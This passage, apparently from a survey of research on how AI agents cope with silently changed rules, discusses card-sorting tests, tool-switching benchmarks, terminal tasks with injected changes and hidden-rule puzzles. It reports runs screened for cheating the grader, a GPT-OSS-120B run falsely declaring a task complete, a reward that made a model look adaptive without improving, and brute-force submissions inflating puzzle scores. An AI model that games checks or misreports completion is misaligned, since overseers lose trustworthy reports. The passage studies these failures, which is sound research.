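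The factory episode shows how an agent can explore well and still not update. GPT-6 Sol had correctly identified all three factors and their directions before the change. Right after the change, it tested two cases that differed only in throughput, which fell slightly in one and rose slightly in the other. With rising throughput, the payoff for overtime was higher (0.12 versus −0.08) and the payoff for resequencing, a milder option, was lower (0.51 versus 0.67). This was enough evidence that the direction had reversed. The next batch contained a case with sharply falling throughput. The old rule called for a strong intervention there, and Sol chose the strongest, rerouting the work. It earned −0.33, the lowest payoff available, while resequencing would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, Sol named the new factor correctly but still gave the old direction for throughput.

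Sol therefore recognised two of the three parts of the change and reported nothing false, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8 for that episode. Although it had re-explored, it made the worst possible choice in the one case where the part it missed mattered.

More exploration does not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to run tests before every batch, GPT-6 Sol went from 99 test cases to 120 and its change recognition rose slightly, from 47.6% to 50.7%, but its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.0%. Luna went from 23 tests to 68 and also recognised slightly more while becoming less accurate. Sol and Luna may have collected more results than they could use, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

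Re-testing old cases is a better sign that an agent has recognised a change than the total number of tests. Within a single model, episodes with more re-tests tended to have better change recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B. Re-testing is the most direct check on whether the rule has changed, because any difference in payoff on an old case must come from the rule. The correlation doesn't establish that the re-tests caused the recognition, since an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to re-test. Comparisons between models are even less informative, as DeepSeek re-tested more cases than Gemini but recognised fewer changes.

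### Recovery by tracking rewards

An agent can recover its score without recognising that anything changed. Any recovery in these experiments is in-context learning in the broad sense, but that term covers both an agent that works out the new rule and replans and one that only shifts towards whatever has scored well recently.

Suppose an agent in the red-key game keeps an expected success rate for each key, starting at 0.5. After each attempt, it moves the estimate for the key it used 30% of the way towards the result, which is the learning rule used for the electric-shock experiments. Five wins raise its estimate for red to about 0.92, while its estimate for the untried blue key stays at 0.5. After the change, one failure lowers its estimate for red to 0.64 and a second lowers it to 0.45, so it fetches the blue key and wins from then on. A plot of its score would show a drop followed by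 a recovery, as the plots for Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 do in Alchemy, even though nothing in this agent represents a lock, a rule or a change. If it had weighted all its results equally, it would have needed six failures to give up on red, so how fast an agent recovers may only reflect how heavily it weights recent results.

*AdaExploreBench* shows that a model's score can improve a lot without the model giving a better account of what changed. When Wang and colleagues left finished cases visible in the prompt, Luna's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 51.5%, but its change recognition stayed at 10%. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 17.5 points, and its recognition also stayed about the same. A model that can see old cases, choices and payoffs can find a past case like the present one and repeat a choice that had a high payoff, without working out the rule. The accuracy figures are averages over the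 whole episode, so the gains may come partly from the batches before the change.

Performance on the blicket task is harder to explain by reward-tracking, because the agent gets no reward when the machine lights up, and it has to state the new rule, which it can't do just by repeating what last worked. In Alchemy the evidence is mixed. When the chemistry was stable, Gemini 2.5 wrote summaries of what each potion does to a stone's colour, shape or size, not just which potions earned high rewards. These summaries are closer to a model of the game than a list of average rewards is. After the change, however, Sawyer and colleagues scored only the value of the stones, so their adaptation result can't show whether the recovery came from those descriptions.

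The paired potions would allow a sharper test. Suppose the agent finds after the change that a red potion now makes small stones large. An agent that knows red and green are opposites can infer, without using a green potion, that it will make large stones small. An agent that tracks rewards separately for each colour has to try the green potion first. An experimenter could score only the first use of each potion whose effect the agent could have inferred from its partner, as the study of four nonsense words did for responses that reverse together.

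Another control is a fresh agent that starts under the new rule with no history. In the factory episode, labour hours keep their role after the change, so an agent that revises only what no longer holds should reach a given accuracy sooner than the fresh agent. An agent that discards everything and relearns should take about as long as the fresh one, and an agent that keeps trusting results from before the change should take longer. Comparing the later trials in Alchemy with the first ten comes close to this control, but the agent there gets a whole new chemistry, so it can keep less of what it learned.

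## Warnings that the rules may change

Researchers often combine a forewarning, such as "The rules of this game may change", with a response policy, which tells the agent what to do after a success or a failure. In the red-key game, the policy might be "If a key fails, try the other one." An agent can follow this policy without knowing why the key failed, but with only the forewarning, it has to work out how to respond.

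A warning raises the agent's initial estimate of how likely a change is, so the agent detects the change sooner. A policy in the prompt can lead the agent to the right key without any such estimate. Prompts often combine the two. For example, the prompt in *AdaExploreBench* paired a warning with advice on spotting the change.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have used this test since the 1940s to measure how easily people switch from one rule to another. The player sees four reference cards, for example one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars, and matches each new card to one of them. A card with two yellow crosses belongs with the triangles if the rule is number, with the blue crosses if it is shape, and with the stars if it is colour. In the classic version, the player can learn the rule and its changes only from the feedback on each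 match. Psychologists call matches that still follow the old rule after a change perseverative errors.

Without a warning, even a perfect player makes mistakes, because only an error reveals that the rule has changed. If there are three possible rules, that error eliminates the old one and leaves two. The player then has an even chance of a second error, so each change causes 1.5 errors on average. In a 64-card test where the rule changes after ten correct matches in a row and each card matches a different reference card under each rule, a perfect player averages 8.5 errors and gets 87% of the cards right.

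A much simpler player does nearly as well. It keeps any rule that works and, after an error, picks one of the other two at random, without remembering which rules it has already rejected. It averages two errors per change and gets about 83% of the cards right. A player can therefore get a good overall score on this test by doing little more than switching rules after errors.

### What the language-model versions tell the player

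Tests of how well language models adapt have given conflicting results. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported that six open-weight models scored far below people. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that three proprietary models reached the human level. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found both kinds of result among ten models.

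| Study | Instructions about the rule | Models | Cards | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Change approach after an error; one wording in three adds that the rule may change | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, two sizes of each | Text | No |
| Hao and colleagues | The rule is number, colour or shape, never a combination | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text or images | With and without |
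| Haznitrama and colleagues | An error means a mistake or a changed rule; keep the same attribute until an error | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Text or images | Yes |

De Langis and colleagues say their instructions state that the rule will change, but only one of their three wordings contains a warning ("the rule may change at any point"). The other two contain only an instruction to try a different rule or revise the strategy after a wrong answer. They averaged the results over all 30 prompts (each wording in ten formats) and did not report the warned prompts separately, so their figures can't show whether the warning helped.

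The original wording also includes a faulty example. It is supposed to illustrate sorting by number, but it marks two yellow triangles as correctly matched with four green triangles, which is a match by shape. This may have confused the models about one of the three rules.

Hao and colleagues changed the rule without notifying the model. Their article quotes only part of the instructions, and that part limits the possible rules but doesn't warn of a change. They also tested the effect of removing the sentence that rules out combinations. Without it, the average number of completed categories (runs of ten correct matches) fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini, from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o and from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude. An agent that knows there are only three possible rules has two left after one error, while an agent that also considers combinations has many more to rule out. Wording can therefore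 affect scores substantially even when it doesn't indicate whether the rule will change.

### Why the 2025 results disagree

The disagreement comes mainly from whether the models could reason before answering. Hao and colleagues tested each model with and without reasoning, and the share of text cards each matched correctly can be calculated from their error counts.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
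|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 87% |

The 30 people in the same study got 85% right. When the proprietary models answered directly, they did about as badly as the open models in the study by de Langis and colleagues. Those open models had to reply with only an option number and got between 27% and 44% right. A player who sorted every card by shape would have got about a third right in that test. The open models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and their accuracy fell as the session went on.

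De Langis and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning because they regard the human test as a measure of quick, automatic responses. This is reasonable for comparing models with people, but it means a low score shows less about a language-model agent, which can usually reason before it acts.

Reasoning may also have helped the models by serving as a memory. The last call in a GPT-4o session used about 20,200 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with reasoning and 6,800 without, which suggests that the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. If so, the model could reread its latest statement of the rule, much as the Alchemy agents could reread their summaries.

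Scores also depended on the input format. With pictures of the cards and step-by-step reasoning, Claude completed 4.8 categories, Gemini 2.9 and GPT-4o 2.5. Gemini and GPT-4o sometimes misread the pictures. Hao and colleagues also replaced the cards with descriptions of alien planetary systems, keeping the logic of the test, and got a similar pattern of results on text. Memory of the familiar card test is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores.

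### A version with a warning and a policy

Haznitrama and colleagues warn the model in their prompt that if it is wrong, "you either made a mistake or the rule has changed", and instruct it to keep the same attribute after a correct answer until it is wrong. The human participants also knew that the rule would change periodically.

In this version the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. Each completed rule scores 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, and an unfinished rule scores 0. A player who makes one error and then five correct matches scores 5/6, or 0.83. On the easier text version, with three possible rules, the 11 human participants averaged 0.86 when they could see their past moves, as the models could. GPT-5 scored 0.85 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84.

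Other models failed with the same instructions, even though all ten could reason. GLM-4.6V scored 0.30 and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23. When feedback had eliminated at least one rule, Qwen still followed an eliminated rule 73% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 0.84 to 0.11 when the cards were pictures. The warning and the policy were not enough for a model that had trouble reading the cards or using the feedback.

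The same measure helps distinguish reasoning from a habit of switching. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Grok models never returned to an eliminated rule in three runs of the easier text version. The player that switches at random would return to one after about a quarter of changes, and would have about a 1% chance of never doing so in 15 changes. This comparison is rough, because some cards match a reference card on two attributes, so a single error can eliminate two rules. Still, the models that never returned to a rejected rule kept track of rejected rules without being told to. The prompt only includes instructions to stay after a success and reconsider after an error.

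### Tools that stop working without notice

Ye's 90-turn scheduling sessions adapt the card test to tool choice rather than a game. The group of tools that works replaces the sorting rule. By default, the agent gets no policy and no warning that this group may change. The tool descriptions are neutral, but the harness keeps the full history, so the agent could see which group last worked.

Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved each session and resumed it in three versions: in one, A worked again; in another, C worked for the first time; and in the third, the control, B continued to work. After turn 65, each version split into three again in the same way, giving nine endings for each of 16 starting sessions. Because the versions share the same history up to the split, the control shows how the agent would have behaved if nothing had changed.

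Ye's score, set-shifting accuracy, is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group of tools in each stretch, so a stretch with no such calls makes the score 0. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn scores (1/3)³ ≈ 0.04, even though it calls a working tool every turn. Ye therefore also reports the share of turns completed. A turn counts as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and every supporting tool it needed, and took no forbidden action such as sending an email. Extra calls to tools that fail don't count against the agent.

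The table gives set-shifting accuracy for the three versions that begin after turn 40, with the share of completed turns in brackets.

| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 (98%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 (94%) | 0.41 (75%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 (100%) | 0.31 (99%) | 0.06 (60%) |
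| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 (80%) | 0.45 (74%) | 0.15 (39%) |

DeepSeek's accuracy halved when the working group changed, so its low scores after a change reflect trouble adapting. GPT-5.5 scored about as badly when nothing changed as when A returned, and it completed almost every turn in both cases. It scored low because it called other groups alongside the working one. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six sessions, behaved similarly when C became the working group, sending 34% of its calls to C and completing 99% of turns.

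Calling several groups at once is a sensible way to schedule a meeting when any tool might fail, although it takes time and money. The request didn't ask the agent to use few tools, so a low set-shifting score is not evidence that GPT-5.5 neglected the goal. Its drop to 87% when C took over is better evidence of difficulty, because on those turns it usually missed the one group that worked.

An agent can leave a turn incomplete without giving up on the request. In one DeepSeek session, the agent settled on group A at the start and kept using it after it stopped working. At turn 41 its calendar tools failed, and it took a meeting time from a supporting tool that compares time zones, then drafted a message proposing 1:30 pm in Room 2A. In another session, a DeepSeek agent with the same request tried tools from B, A and then C, and proposed the same time and room. Ye's measure counts only the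 second agent's turn as complete. There is some reason for this, since the first agent had not confirmed the time with a working calendar tool, but that agent was still pursuing the user's goal.

### Whether a policy reveals an ability or supplies a procedure

Ye's prompt gives agents a response policy of reusing what last worked and switching after a failure. The table shows the prompt's effect on accuracy and the share of turns on which agents missed the working group entirely when that group was C.

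| Model | Set-shifting accuracy without the policy | With the policy | Turns that missed C without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The prompt supplies most of the procedure that the test measures. Most of GPT-5.5's improvement probably came from the ban on mixing groups, since the model had scored only 0.28 in the control sessions even though it missed the working group on just 2% of turns. The fall from 18% to 0% is a better measure of how much the policy improved its adaptation. The policy helped DeepSeek more, because that model had often stayed with a failed group.

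To follow the policy, the agent still has to read the results in its history, recognise which tools belong to the same group and choose another group to try. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could do this once they had the instruction, so their earlier failures don't show that they were incapable of it. MiMo and Gemini Flash-Lite had the same instruction and still missed C on about half of the turns, so at least part of their difficulty was in carrying out the procedure.

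The policy's instruction to avoid "sticking with one that has stopped working" also hints at a warning, because it implies that a tool can stop working. Ye didn't test the warning, the switching rule and the ban on mixing separately, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A prompt stating only that any group may stop working would reveal more about the agent, because an agent that then switched groups after a failure would have worked out the policy for itself.

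Another of Ye's experiments comes closer to this because it gave agents a fact instead of a procedure. Separate tests used tools for diagnosing software faults and tools for cloud storage. The descriptions presented the tool groups either as parts of one service that the agent needed to combine or as rival providers that could each do the whole job. Neither version mentioned a change or what to do after a failure. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per turn when the descriptions presented the groups as rivals. GPT-5.5 went from using all five cloud-storage groups to about one, so it had been calling many groups partly because of what it understood about them.

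Using fewer groups helped only when the agent chose the right one. DeepSeek's set-shifting accuracy on the fault-diagnosis tools rose from 0.02 to 0.26. Gemini Flash-Lite used about one cloud-storage group, but it usually picked one that didn't work and scored 0.04.

Unreliable tools would better test whether an agent understands the policy it follows. In Ye's experiments, a group of tools either always works or always fails, so switching after one failure is always right. Ye suggests making failures random in future work, which would reveal agents that follow the policy literally. A lock that sometimes sticks would do the same in the red-key game.

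## The same task with the change or rule disclosed and withheld

An experimenter can measure how much a description of a change helps an agent by giving it the same changed task with and without the description in the prompt. Singh and colleagues did this with seven models on their terminal tasks. These are not games, but the change works as it does in the red-key game.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

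In the red-key game, the experimenter knows what to change because only the keys matter. An agent in a terminal can usually solve a task with many different commands and files, so a change chosen at random may not affect it. Singh and colleagues therefore start from runs that succeeded. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses GPT-5.5 in every role. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI discards the task if all eight attempts fail. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists assumptions they relied on but the instruction did not guarantee, such as which files exist, which tools work, what the agent has permission to do, or how commands behave. Finally, it proposes changes that would each break one assumption and edits the computer's setup to make them.

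In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small model and register it. The successful runs started the server with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a script, also named `nohup`, that runs in place of the standard command and returns an error instead of starting the server. The server still starts without `nohup`. In one run on the changed task, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, dropped `nohup` and completed the task. In another, it got the same error, kept using `nohup` and never got the server working.

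AGNI checks that the old solution fails and a new one works, and it requires at least one of eight fresh attempts by GPT-5.5 to succeed. GPT-5.5 also reads these attempts and rejects the task if any of them succeeded without responding to the change or tried to cheat the grader. This guards against the shortcuts that let an agent in a grid game win without noticing the change. The check seems to have worked for other models too, because at most 2.7% of any model's successful runs avoided the changed component.

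The checks also affect how hard the test is. If GPT-5.5 copes with one change in 30% of attempts and another in 5%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% for the first and 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% for the second. AGNI therefore drops most of the changes that GPT-5.5 rarely copes with, which makes the test easier and favours GPT-5.5 over the other models. Requiring the old solution to fail makes the test harder, because it removes changes that would have done little damage.

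Singh and colleagues also chose the final tasks to include changes that had hurt two other models a little, moderately and a lot. The average drop in success depends partly on this mix, so it is not an estimate of how much a typical software update would hurt an agent.

### How far success fell

The main test set has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The last column of the table shows the adaptation gap divided by the original success rate.

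| Model | Original task | Silently changed task | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of original success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
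| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

Average success also fell on two smaller sets, from 63.6% to 37.6% on one and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other.

Success on the original tasks poorly predicted success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi and DeepSeek on the original tasks but trailed both by more than 12 points after the change. GPT-OSS-120B also lost its lead over Grok after the change and scored below it.

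The gap in points can understate the loss when a model's original success rate is low, because the rate can't fall below zero. On the hardest set, Mistral's gap was 14.3 points, about half of GPT-5.4-mini's 29.3. But Mistral's success rate fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, a loss of about two thirds, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell by about two fifths.

Singh and colleagues tested three models at several levels of reasoning effort, and more reasoning before each command helped two of them. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success by 9.1 points on the original tasks and 20.4 points on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B gained 9.2 points on the original tasks and 13.1 on the changed ones. Kimi did best on the changed tasks at medium effort and worse at high effort.

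### How much disclosure recovered

In the disclosed version, the agent gets the same changed computer and, at the end of its instructions, a note of two to six sentences that states the change but not the remedy. Singh and colleagues divide the disclosure gain by the adaptation gap to get the recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (disclosed − silent) / (original − silent).

The average recovery fraction on the main set was 71.7%, and the seven models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 94.5% originally and 61.9% without the note, a gap of 32.6 points. A recovery fraction within this range would mean that the note added 19.3 to 26.8 points, bringing the model to between 81.2% and 88.7%, still 6 to 13 points below its original rate.

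These shortfalls occurred even though the agents knew what had changed. The agents may have failed to find another solution or to carry it out. The changed task may also be harder, since a working solution can take more steps. To check this, an experimenter could show the agent the new solution as well and measure how often it still fails.

Some of the notes must have nearly given away the solution. An agent told that `nohup` will not start the server has an obvious next step, as does a player told that the red key no longer works when there is only one other key. Other changes leave more to work out. In one task, Git, a program that tracks versions of files, reuses an old decision and keeps an outdated biography, and prints only a notice that it has reused the decision. An agent that knows this must still find the missing text in the project's history. The recovery fraction averages over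 both kinds of task, so a high value does not show that the agents did much replanning.

Singh and colleagues also don't report two useful comparisons. The first is a control note of the same length, for example one that accurately describes a part of the computer that hasn't changed. Any added note might make an agent more careful, and without this control that effect counts towards the disclosure gain. The second is a forewarning, such as "Some tools on this computer may not behave as usual." If a forewarning closed most of the gap, the agents' main difficulty would have been that they didn't expect a change.

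The agent also reads the note before it types its first command, so it can plan for the changed computer from the start and never has to give up a plan it has begun. Singh and colleagues therefore say that the disclosed version does not measure adaptation itself. In the red-key game, by contrast, the announcement comes at round six, after the agent has won five times with the red key.

An experimenter could bring the terminal tasks closer to this by adding the note only after the change has caused its first error. The agent would then have a failed plan and a correct explanation of the failure. If it did as well as an agent given the note from the beginning, the difficulty would be in noticing and explaining the change. If it did worse, the plan it had already begun, or the damage from its first commands, would be part of the problem.

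### Noticing the change and explaining it

Most agents that failed the silent version had seen signs of the change. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to read every run on the changed tasks and mark how far the agent got. An agent recognised the change if it treated something as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a fix, and revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

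| Share of runs on the changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Repeated a failed method at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

The two models recognised the change equally often. After recognising it, GPT-5.5 almost always explained and fixed the problem, and its failures came mostly from runs in which it never treated anything as unexpected. Grok's success rate fell 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, another 8 before a successful revision and about 12 more before task completion.

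The disclosure gain therefore probably has different causes in the two models. The note contains both an alert that something has changed and a description of the change. GPT-5.5 may mainly need the alert, and Grok the description, so a large gain does not by itself show that an agent failed to notice the change.

Recognition was this common partly because a terminal often prints an error message that names the failing command. In Wang and colleagues' business decision tasks, agents saw only payoffs, and in 36.3% of eligible episodes they described the rule identically before and after the change.

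Some changes to terminal tasks also produce no error message. In one task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes and decoded the files. GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious in one run, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

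Agents sometimes stopped even though they could see that they had not reached the goal. One task asked for exactly three files, and a repeated header line in the input caused the agent's script to create a fourth. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B noticed the extra file, tried to delete it under the wrong name, saw that the count was still four, and declared the task complete. Mistral stopped immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. Such runs are hard to explain as failures to detect the change, but the agent may have lacked the ability to find a fix or the persistence to look for one.

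Both models succeeded more often when they diagnosed the problem before revising their strategy. Grok completed the task in 64% of runs with a diagnosis before the revision and 20% of runs with a revision but no diagnosis. GPT-5.5 completed it in 96% and 68%, respectively. Some changes may be easier both to explain and to fix, so the difference does not prove that the diagnosis caused the success. The judge also knew about the change and whether each run had passed. It was instructed not to infer the earlier stages from this information, but it may have done so anyway.

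### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to see whether practice narrows the gap. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They also tried ECHO, which adds training to predict the terminal's output. All the test tasks were new to the model. The last column of the table shows success on the changed tasks divided by success on the originals.

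| Training | Original tasks | Silently changed tasks | Gap (points) | Share of original success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in its original and changed form | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

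Ordinary training raised both success rates but widened the gap, because the model improved most on tasks that worked as expected. ECHO nearly doubled the share of successes that remained after a change (last column), so it looks better on that measure than on the gap. Training on changed tasks narrowed the gap to about its size before training and raised success on those tasks fourfold.

AGNI produced both the training and test changes, so training on changed tasks may partly have taught the models what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On test tasks from a different source, success after a silent change rose only from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with paired training. Singh and colleagues don't report how the trained models did when the change was disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at discovering changes or at working around them.

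Requiring the model to label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying improved results further. Adding this requirement to the prompt of the model trained on paired tasks raised its success on the changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training a model with the labels from the start raised success to 37.9%.

Rewarding the labels directly did not help much. One reward gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure, provided the model had responded to that failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label. With this reward, a diagnosis or revision followed a failure within two commands 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model showed more signs of adapting without adapting better, so counting only diagnoses and revisions would have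 made it look like a much better replanner.

### A card that states the hidden rules

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a length-matched control for hidden rules. It tests agents on grid puzzles in the style of the video game *The Witness*. The agent draws a path from a start to a goal and submits it. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and when the game rejects a path, it highlights the cells that broke a rule. The agent sees the board as text, can keep notes on the rules it suspects, and has 300 actions per level. The rules stay the same across levels within a game.

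The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each solved level, it divides the average number of actions that human players needed by the number the agent used, and squares the result. An agent that takes 25 actions where people took 20 scores (20/25)² = 0.64 on that level. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 for the five levels in this experiment. An unsolved level ends the run, so an agent that solves only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

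Ning and colleagues tested agents on eight games, using one of three prompts. The first had no extra text, and the second had a rule card stating the game's rules and what each action does. The third had text as long as the rule card that also explained the actions but gave only general advice, such as keeping rules short and deleting any that an observation contradicts. This third prompt, a control, resembles the response policies in prompts for changed tasks, because it describes how to look for a rule without revealing one. Each model played each game five times.

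| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card | Runs solving all five levels (advice → card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 → 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 30 → 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 → 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on other puzzles | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 8 → 31 of 40 |

Stating the rules raised Opus 5's score by 34 points over the general advice and GPT-6 Astra's by 30, and both models then solved everything. Their main difficulty was therefore finding the rules, at least on these five early levels. The gains over no extra text were 38 and 35 points, because the general advice also helped a little. Qwen gained 2.1 points with the rule card and half that with the control text, but its scores varied by several points between repetitions, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

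Qwen's low score with the card shows that it could not use the rules even when it was given them, so its score of 8 does not reflect only a failure to discover them. A test of adaptation therefore needs a measure of ability. Singh and colleagues check ability with the original task, which their models could usually solve. A game with hidden rules has no original version, so the disclosed version has to serve as the check.

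The trained version of Qwen had practised on 22 other puzzle games whose rules were also hidden, with rewards for solving levels and a small penalty for each call to the model. Its score rose by about 8 points without a card and about 38 points with one. By this comparison, practice at discovering rules mainly improved the model's use of rules it was given. The score with the card may understate the improvement, because the harness made a random move whenever the trained model returned no plan. This happened in 57% of its calls, often because the model ran out of room while reasoning about the rules.

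The human players had no rule card, and their action counts include the attempts they made while discovering the rules, so the near-perfect scores do not mean that informed models play better than people who know the rules.

As in the hidden-rule version of the key game, the agent in these puzzles has no winning routine to give up. Comparing agents with and without the rule card therefore shows how much harder the task is when they have to learn a rule themselves, but not how hard it is to unlearn one. To measure both, an experimenter could change a rule after the fifth level and give some agents a card with the new rule. Comparing the agents that got no card with fresh agents that also had none would show how much harder the old experience made the task.

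Four of the eight games use publicly documented rules from *The Witness*, and Ning and colleagues say that models may have read about them in training. Partly recognising a rule instead of inferring it would raise an agent's score without the card and make disclosure look less valuable than it would be for a new rule.

### An opponent's strategy, disclosed and hidden

In a two-player game, the opponent's strategy determines how the game responds to the agent, so an experimenter can disclose or withhold it like a rule. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this in computer-generated card games with betting. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, some with the opponent's strategy appended to the rulebook and some without it. The researchers used the same deals in both conditions.

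With disclosure, the models gained an average of 0.72 more chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). This is a sizeable effect, since the best and worst of the twelve models in the main tournament were about three chips per game apart. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.90 and Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest model, gained 0.45. Only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant on its own. The intervals are too wide to show whether disclosure helps strong models more than weak ones.

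For five smaller games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored each model between them.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A score of 1 is the best response, and the scores slightly above it are within sampling error. The disclosed strategy helped only the models that could work out how to use it. The two stronger models used it almost perfectly, but Llama did no better in these games with it than without it, much as the untrained Qwen did little better with a rule card.

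The loss from hiding the strategy is weak evidence about adaptation here. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones. An agent saw only a few of its opponent's actions, so it could hardly have discovered the strategy. This condition is close to a silent change with almost no feedback, and even an agent that replanned perfectly would do worse in it than if it were told the strategy. If the agent played against the same program for fifty deals with a record of earlier deals in its prompt, the remaining difference between the conditions would measure how well it learns its opponent.

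### A test with no disclosed version

ARC-AGI-3 withholds both the rules and the goal, and its scores are reported without a matching test in which the agent is told both. Ning and colleagues point out that these scores also depend on the harness, which differs between submissions. On 17 private puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 30.6 with their usual harness and 11.3 with a minimal one, similar to ARC-AGI-3's, that removed the text board, the notes and other support. Without a disclosed version for comparison, a low score may therefore reflect the harness as much as the model's ability to discover rules.

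A harness can also change how an agent finds a solution. Prime-Agent, a harness that lets the model write and run code, has reached 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. When Ning and colleagues used it on the same 17 games, Opus 5's score rose to 68.1. They then read the records to see how the agent had solved each level. The score fell to 55.3 when they excluded levels that a script had solved without calling the model again or by submitting paths until one worked, along with every level after the first such case. It fell to 4.4 when they counted only levels for which the model had written out the winning moves itself.

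That last figure doesn't estimate Opus 5's score without code, which was 30.6. A program that submits paths until one works can win without the model ever learning the rule, so a high score on a hidden-rule test is weaker evidence of discovery than it appears, particularly when failed submissions carry little penalty. Writing a program to search for a valid path is still a reasonable way to pursue the goal, and the program may encode a rule that the model worked out.

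## False, partial and ignored information about a change

An experimenter can also announce a rule change that never happens. The prompt then contradicts the game, and the agent's moves show which of the two it relies on. To test this in the red-key game, the experimenter decides separately at round six whether to replace the red key with the blue one and whether to add "The red key no longer opens the exit. The blue key does." to the prompt.

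Combining the two choices gives four cells. The table shows which key each of three simple agents would fetch from round six on, after winning five rounds with the red key. The text-follower only follows announcements, the feedback-follower's only rule is to switch after a failure, and the goal-pursuer replans.

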